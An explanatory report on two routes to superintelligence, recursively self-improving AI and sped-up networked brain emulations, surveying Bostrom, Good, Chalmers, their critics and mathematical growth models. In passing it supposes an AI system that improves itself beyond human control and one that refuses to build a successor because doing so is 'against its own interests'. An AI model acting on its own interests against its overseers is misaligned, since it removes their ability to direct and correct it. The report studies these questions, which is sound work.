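# Two routes to superintelligence: AI that improves itself, and fast, networked brain emulations

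## What superintelligence is, and two ways it might arise

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. None exists yet. The definition is lightly adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is still the usual starting point for the subject.

Generality is the key part of the definition. Bats read sonar better than people do, calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs have long beaten everyone at chess. The list is now much longer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mentions AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and others that moved a 500,000-line program into a new programming language in under two weeks. A superintelligence would have to outperform people in nearly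 every field. Bostrom's general definition compares it with the best individual minds, but Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

Bostrom counts five possible paths to such a system, including genetic enhancement and implants that connect brains to computers. This report covers two others. On the AI route, AI systems design better AI systems. On the emulation route, people copy human brains into software, run the copies fast and link them together.

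### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An intellect can be superior in more than one way, and Bostrom separates three forms.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means by several factors of ten. The simplest example is a human brain running as software on fast hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem so slow to it that a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

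A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. Companies and academic fields are weaker forms of collective intelligence. Bostrom illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

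Some readers doubted that arithmetic. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed how science is organised. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count is informal and the two explanations are hard to tell apart, but under either one, multiplying the number of scientists by a million would increase scientific output by much less than that.

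Quality superintelligence, the least clearly defined of the three, is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The nearest example is the gap between people and chimpanzees. Bostrom attributes that gap to particular features of the human brain, such as the machinery for complex language. Raw computing power does not explain it, since elephants and whales probably have more than we do. Nor does organisation, since ants have plenty, or teaching, since intensively trained chimpanzees still fall far short. A mind with another faculty that is as useful as language but that humans lack would be a quality superintelligence. Whether people could follow its reasoning is disputed.

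The forms suit different work, since speed helps with long chains of steps that must run in order, while having more minds helps with jobs that can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

Bostrom nevertheless argues that any form of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the others. In a sceptical lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) calls this conclusion odd, using speeded-up intelligence as his example. His doubt is fair up to a point, because Bostrom's claim assumes that human-style thinking can, with enough time, discover how to build a better kind of mind, and it has not done so yet.

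### The AI route: machines that design machines

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and to a 1959 discussion by the statistician I. J. Good. In a better-known passage from 1965 (reproduced at organism.earth), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

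Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, but a longer excerpt at Gizmodo includes it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Good also expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that guess has held up better, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. Good declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would use.

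This argument depends heavily on the definition. If a machine beats every human at every intellectual activity, it also beats every human at designing machines. But the passage leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to design. If each improvement were much harder to find than the one before, progress could become very slow. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument from explicit premises to address such gaps.

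Good's loop can also run without a program that rewrites its own code, though popular accounts often picture one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the idea as a feedback process in technological development that can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the process is now called, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved ones continue the work. The share of the work that humans still do can vary enormously, so any claim about RSI needs to specify it.

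People can easily mistake rapid progress in AI for recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Human engineers with growing budgets could produce all of this growth without any help from AI.

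AI can also do some of the improving and still leave the process as it was. A model that criticises and redrafts its own answer has improved one answer, and the next task starts from the same model. If the model writes training data for its successor, the improvement lasts. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, show what is still missing with a short formula. Simplified, it reads:

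X_next = I(X_now; Φ)

Here X is whatever someone wants to improve, Φ is the feedback on how well it performs, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and applies the good ones. If the improver stays fixed, the loop can produce a better X every time it runs without getting any better at making improvements.

Recursive gain means that the improver gets better too. A coding model that becomes better at building websites has improved, and the gain is recursive if it also becomes better at designing the training of the next model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. One system in that survey, Hyperagents, pairs an agent that does tasks with a second agent that revises it, and the second agent can also be revised. Passing this check is necessary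 for recursive gain but not sufficient, because a revised improver can be worse than the old one.

Even then, an explosion need not follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates ordinary acceleration, in which AI help makes research faster, from a self-amplifying regime, which begins when a small gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. On this account, no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold, because it also depends on how many easy discoveries are left in the field. A fairly modest system could therefore cross it while a brilliant one, working in a field with no easy discoveries left, could fail to.

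The AI route could lead to any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Faster hardware produces speed superintelligence, mass copying produces collective superintelligence, and quality superintelligence would have to come from better designs. Recursive self-improvement matters most for quality, because a search for new designs can change how the system thinks.

### The emulation route: copying a mind that already works

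Whole-brain emulation avoids the problem of designing a mind. It aims to produce a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings in enough detail to think as the brain did. Writers call the resulting mind an emulation or an upload.

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, outlines how a brain could be emulated. Technicians freeze the brain or turn it into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software traces the neurons and their connections from image to image and assembles a three-dimensional map. Programmers combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large enough computer runs the result. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. But the physicist Richard Jones, cited in *Superintelligence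 Reading Group 3*, argues that the model would have to go down to the level of molecules and that the project is infeasible.

If brain emulation works, an emulation running at biological speed would be a person, or something close to one, with the talents and blind spots of the original. It would not be a superintelligence.

An emulation runs faster on faster hardware. Once it runs thousands of times faster than a human brain, it fits Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence. Its subjective time, the time it would experience, is clock time multiplied by the speed-up.

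A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a copied emulation starts with everything the original knew. Ten thousand copies of one good engineer might amount to a collective superintelligence if they could divide their work well. Bostrom expects such a "copy clan" to avoid much of the conflict over aims that slows human organisations. But the clan would lack an ordinary team's variety of knowledge and habits of thought until the copies' experiences made them different.

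Bostrom argues that the earliest linked emulations could not simply pool their thoughts or swap memories like files, because each brain stores its concepts in its own patterns, with no common format. They would have to talk, though they could talk very fast. Copies of a single brain would at least begin with the same patterns, which might make sharing easier.

Distance also slows communication between fast emulations. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the globe. For a mind running a million times faster than a brain, that is more than eighteen hours of subjective time each way, about as long as the journey takes by jet. Very fast emulations would probably have to run in the same building to work together.

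None of this changes how the emulated mind thinks. A faster emulation goes through the same steps in less time, and given the same inputs it reaches the conclusions the slow version would have reached eventually. A copy adds another mind of the same kind. Bostrom (1998) had already made this distinction in an e-mail discussion, calling a sped-up human mind "weak" superintelligence and a qualitatively better one "strong". The argument was that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equal to a human's.

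Allsop (1998) objected that the prehistoric soup of molecules was less intelligent than a dog, yet had produced both dogs and people. That is true, but evolution did this by changing what it worked on. The example supports Bostrom's later claim that one kind of mind might eventually build another, though it does not show that running a mind faster is the same as making it think better.

Two further steps, both speculative, could take emulations to quality superintelligence. The first is to edit the emulated brain. Experimenters could add neurons to one region, or make existing ones more excitable, and observe the effects, which would be far more difficult in a living brain. The second is to integrate a group of emulations so closely that they become a single mind. Bostrom thinks a collective could become a quality superintelligence this way, but his book doesn't give a method for doing it.

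### Where the routes cross

Success on either route would probably speed up the other. Emulated AI researchers, copied by the thousand and running at a thousand times normal speed, could do centuries of work on AI design within months. They could also study their own software and hardware, and if that made them better researchers, emulations would also improve themselves recursively.

AI could in turn help develop brain emulation. Bostrom (2009), in an earlier essay also called *Superintelligence*, lists uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, noting that even AI far beyond human level would not be certain to succeed.

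A research team that understood some of the brain's computational tricks, but could not yet copy a whole brain, might use those tricks in an AI system. Bostrom calls the result neuromorphic AI and thinks it would probably arrive before a complete emulation. He therefore expects AI to reach superintelligence first even if emulation research goes well.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

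Nobody has observed either route from start to finish, so the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. A philosophical argument can show what follows from its premises and reveal hidden assumptions, but the premises need independent support. Mathematical models make the assumptions exact. They can show, for instance, how strongly an outcome depends on whether discoveries get harder to find, but not how fast that actually happens.

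Experiments with self-improving AI programs test actual loops, but a good result shows only that a loop worked on certain tasks for a certain number of rounds. It may not keep working on harder tasks or over many more rounds. Measurements inside AI companies are valuable because they cover research at full scale, but the companies decide what outsiders see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that current evaluations measure parts of the loop but do not yet identify how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of its successor.

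For emulation, laboratory neuroscience can show what researchers can scan and simulate now. Most of that work uses brains much smaller than ours, and success with a fly would not guarantee success with a person. Engineers can estimate how fast emulations might run and how many a given computer could hold, but only for an assumed level of detail, and a wrong assumption can change the answer by many factors of ten. Studies of human groups provide real data on when adding people helps, but the people studied are not identical or sped up, as emulations might be.

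Forecasts are useful for judging which route might come first, but they record what informed people expect, and they go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field. The closest available evidence on whether people could understand a superintelligence comes from human efforts to understand proofs and strategies that AI has already produced, although the systems that produced them are not superintelligent.

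## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expanded the argument into numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. AI, in this argument, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, Chalmers's label for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

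1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose limits to make the premises easier to defend, and they allow a much slower process than the word "explosion" suggests.

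### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour here, which leaves aside whether the emulation is conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it faster.

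Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weak point in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and anyone who asks how easily it evolves necessarily lives on one of them. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Because Chalmers (2012) takes this worry seriously, he rests the premise mainly on emulation in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

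The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, improving the act of reproduction does not make the children more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

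Brain emulation may not be an extendible method. A better emulation is a more faithful one, and once the copy behaves like the original, extra fidelity adds no intelligence. Emulations could speed up the search for an extendible method, but Chalmers concludes that emulation alone would not reach AI+.

There is a good reply to this, and Chalmers gives a version of it in the later paper. A being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be far beyond any human, even if all its thoughts were of an ordinary human kind. A team of emulations would have to run about 160 million times faster than biological brains to match that example, but a much slower team would still outperform any human organisation at work that needs only thinking.

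Whether such a team counts as AI+ is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers stipulates in his original argument that speed alone does not add intelligence, a restriction that is absent from Bostrom's classification.

### The proportionality thesis

The intelligence explosion is the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and that each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first system's creators. If a hundredfold gain is enough for AI++, the premise that AI+ will lead to AI++ is true.

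This chain depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the chain can stall. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the systems keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024) makes two convincing objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The first is that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so the example comes from a single favourable period. The second is that the example confuses intelligence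 with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

A parody shows the same gap. Chalmers reports that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley proposed a "superteacher", who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how good they can become. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but showing that it does requires evidence about AI design.

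The argument treats intelligence as a single measurable quantity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that growth that looks exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that a change of scale can make the argument fail, and restricts it to measures on which AI++ would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale at all, since an AI system can excel at some tasks and fail at obvious ones.

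Chalmers gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. This makes the argument more modest, because if programming improved enormously and scientific judgement did not, the explosion would be limited to programming.

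### What could stop the process

Chalmers groups the possible failures under three headings, which include structural obstacles and correlation obstacles. Structural obstacles prevent self-amplification. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. The gains might also shrink with each generation, which Chalmers considers the most serious structural obstacle. Correlation obstacles arise when the ability that grows has little connection with the abilities that matter.

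Manifestation obstacles are the "defeaters" in the premises. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or forbid it, and an AI+ system might see that creating a more capable successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first.

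### Effort, difficulty and reinvestment

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, describes the process as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* define optimisation power as the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. Once an AI system does much of the work on its own design, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance rises just as fast, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Growth speeds up if recalcitrance rises more slowly than optimisation power, and slows down if it rises faster.

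Bostrom expected low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, so he thought going from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes, days, months or years than decades. His reasons included additional hardware, large amounts of unread text, and the chance that a single missing insight was holding back progress. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion answered that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains, which developers have probably already used up. The missing insight is possible, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

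Bostrom also appealed to history, arguing that if computing capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling as systems improve. But effort was not constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace by using vastly more labour and capital. This suggests that recalcitrance rose, at least for hardware. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that his book offers its equations "for illustration only". That is a fair defence of the equations, but it leaves the forecast of a fast rise in intelligence with less support.

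*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), from the same institute, treats the question as one about the return on reinvestment. An AI system uses its thinking to make itself smarter, which lets it do more thinking. The return is how much further improvement that additional thinking produces.

Yudkowsky explains the intelligence explosion by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. With k below one, the reaction levels off, and with k above one, it grows by itself. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a self-improving AI's return on each improvement is below one, the result is what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. A return slightly above one produces a "combustion" that gradually speeds up the economy, and a return well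 above one produces an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also counts fizzles and limited speed-ups as possible results of recursive self-improvement.

The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on both the return on each step and the time each step takes. A small share of its neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost instantly, had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that can rewrite its software in an afternoon could improve much faster than one that needs a new chip factory for every step, even if each step brought the same gain.

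Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to evolve. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI system could enlarge or speed up its equivalent of a brain.

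Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Its larger weakness is the one Thorstad found in the Turing example. The comparison covers only the range from apes to people, but the argument depends on what happens above human intelligence. The comparison is still evidence against the view that improvements to minds always become drastically harder. The point about brains is stronger because it rests on a real difference between AI and everything in economic history.

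### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that rapid growth would continue from there. Growth that looks unstoppable often slows or stops. A well-known 1960 model had world population reaching infinity in 2026, whereas the actual figure is about eight billion.

One reason to doubt the argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. AI systems that replaced human researchers would also have only the harder ideas left to find.

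That is true, but harder problems slow progress only when research effort doesn't keep up. Transistor counts kept doubling for decades, even though each doubling was harder than the last, because the industry kept adding researchers. We cannot tell from the drug figures whether AI researchers would multiply faster than their problems get harder.

Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Experiments might be such a bottleneck in AI research because they need scarce computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the issue is whether computing power and research labour are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips would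 spend most of their time waiting. If they are good substitutes, the researchers could make up for the missing chips by choosing better experiments.

Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents work around obstacles. A researcher who runs short of computing power looks for tests that need less of it, whereas a reactor does not push its control rod back out. This ingenuity has limits, since someone still has to mine materials and build factories. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck could rule out the most extreme scenarios and still leave a very fast one.

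There are also physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and that packing more of them together makes chips overheat. Chalmers replies that human brains are unlikely to be close to the best that physics allows. The laws of physics could eventually stop an explosion, but they would prevent superintelligence only if they stopped it soon. Shortages of energy, money and factories seem more likely to limit it that early.

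Thorstad's most technical objection is that intelligence grows slowly in response to its inputs. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thompson and colleagues, whose survey Thorstad also cites, found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

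The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they look. Both games use Elo ratings, where every 400-point advantage multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The objection still holds for the other measures, but none of them shows how much more AI research a better system can do, which is the quantity most important to the argument.

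Finally, Thorstad says that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. That seems right for the claim that growth will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people, but weaker claims need less evidence. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak form is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a short burst of self-improvement that matters for safety is credible. Growth could slow exactly as Thorstad predicts, but only after machines have passed the best human performance.

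### Hanson: progress comes from everywhere

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI system could get far ahead of the rest of the world by itself. He and Yudkowsky began debating this in late 2008, and a volume by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala collects the exchange. According to Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's argument, which Hanson has not confirmed, progress comes from many contributors, no single agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of the advances in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. On this view, a lone system improving itself would be competing with an economy whose members trade and copy one another's innovations.

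Yudkowsky replies that earlier innovators could not reinvest their gains in better brains, so their record may not apply to an AI system that can. This shows that a runaway lead is possible, but not that it is likely. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds the stricter condition that self-improvement must be the system's fastest way to advance, not just a fast one. If the system could get better improvements by buying or copying them from others, its rivals could usually do the same.

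Hanson's objection is about where an explosion would happen, and it leaves room for one spread across many companies and machines. He has predicted that once AI does most of the work, the world economy could double in between a month and a year. In response to Chalmers, he complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that at three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would be nowhere near the gap between a human and a mouse.

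### Chollet: intelligence depends on its situation

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of an isolated mind that makes itself smarter. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that the environment is currently the limit on our intelligence. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve less than Good's argument suggests. In the same essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), Chollet argues that a single brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions of human brains that have existed has done so.

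The historical argument is too weak to support its conclusion. Billions of people had failed to build an aeroplane before the first one flew. A single person without inherited knowledge might never have built one, but AI systems do not have to work that way. They can use the written record of human science and divide the work among many copies. The proper comparison is between a community of AI systems doing research and the human community that built them.

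Chalmers responds to the point about surroundings by arguing that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, designers can provide them. They could use robots or simulated environments and let AI systems interact with one another. This would take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but the argument would still hold.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to the reader's summary *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*. Roughly, the theorem is that no problem-solving method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But it also applies to people and chimpanzees, and people are still far better than chimpanzees at a huge range of real-world problems. Superintelligence requires only the same kind of advantage over people.

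Only Chollet's point about time holds up. Learning about the world requires contact with it, and a drug trial or a crop can't be rushed. Self-improvement could run fastest where a computer can check the results, as in programming and much of mathematics, and would be slower where it has to wait for physical processes.

### What would count as evidence

The logic of Chalmers's argument is sound, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises, most of which are empirical. Progress in AI and brain emulation bears on whether human-level machines will be built. A method is extendible if, after bringing a system to human level in some field, it keeps working beyond that level without a new invention each time.

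Evidence about proportionality has to come from several generations of AI systems, because a single generation, however impressive, gives only one point on the curve. For each generation, researchers would need to know how much it speeds up work on its successor and how much harder that work has become. Liu and colleagues recommend studying gains across generations together with the time each takes, the resources it uses, and whether the improvements carry over to other fields. Measuring that carry-over would also test whether better programming ability improves other abilities. To find bottlenecks, a laboratory could vary computing power and research labour separately to see which limits progress.

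*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects to the whole idea of an intelligence explosion because no AI architecture had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. This weakens any claim that an explosion was already under way, but it counts for less against Chalmers, whose amplification step begins only once machines are more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Below that level, people may still do the parts of the research that AI cannot, and how fast their share shrinks is useful evidence. Motivational defeaters are harder to study in advance because they depend on decisions that governments, companies and perhaps AI+ systems have yet to make.

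## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Chalmers's argument needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. A growth equation turns that requirement into a number that researchers can try to estimate. The standard one is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r is the returns parameter. Doubling A doubles the rate of improvement when r is 1, more than doubles it when r is higher, and less than doubles it when r is lower.

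Suppose that A begins at 1 and k is 1 per year. The equation then gives these values:

| Returns parameter | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 19 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 55 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | no finite value |

With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.8, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With r = 1.2, growth is singular, meaning that A passes every finite level before the end of year 5. Yet after one year the highest value in the table is only about 23% above the lowest, a gap that noisy measurements of AI capability could easily hide.

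The philosopher Toby Ord studies this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and is not sure that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The model would stop applying at some limit before then. Up to that limit, the singular curve could describe much of the rise better than an exponential.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress across the economy:

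dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, which Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of technology halves when A quadruples.

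A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. AI software could supply them much faster. Let A now be the efficiency of the software, and C the computing power that a company devotes to AI research. The amount of AI labour is then:

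L = CA

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the standard growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ is greater than β, because the additional AI researchers then more than make up for the rising difficulty of the work. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the bottom row of the table. Swapping the two values makes r 0.8.

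Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show the same contest without exponents. The model starts with one AI researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, and each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before. If it takes three times as many, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If it takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite at month 8.

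Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, but the two can have different values. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.4 and r is 1.2. Several papers use the letter r for the ratio, so their figures cannot be used as r in the growth equation.

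Progress can be rapid even when the returns to research are below 1. If the returns are 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in a month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months.

Ord points out that this version of the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence, because A measures efficiency. He treats the result as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But a huge number of mediocre researchers might achieve very little. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

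Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips across more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and its speed depends on the slower of the two.

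Tasks that still need humans can limit research output fairly loosely. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, automating half the tasks could raise output at most sixfold, and automating nine-tenths at most about 370-fold, even with unlimited AI labour. If no task could make up for any other, automating nine-tenths could raise output at most tenfold.

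### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. They design a system, train it, test it and use it to help build the next one. The generation time is the length of a full round. Ord's main result is that singular growth depends on how quickly the generation time shrinks.

If every round takes six months, only ten rounds fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end. In continuous time, a growth rate of A² would make A infinite in a finite time, but adding A² in each six-month round only makes A grow much faster than exponentially.

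Let T_n be the length of round n, and ΔA_n the amount that the round adds to A. Ord's theorem says that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … has a finite total

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit

For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, infinitely many rounds of self-improvement must fit into that time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. The first condition requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing in that pattern, never take more than two years in total, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year eventually take longer than any fixed period, even though their length also approaches zero.

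A system cannot grow to infinity in finite time if its rounds of improvement get shorter too slowly, even if each round brings large gains. Ord compares two systems. The first multiplies A by 2^A in every round, and round n takes 1/n years. The second adds only 1/n to A in round n, which takes 1/n^1.01 years. The second system grows to infinity in finite time, but the first does not.

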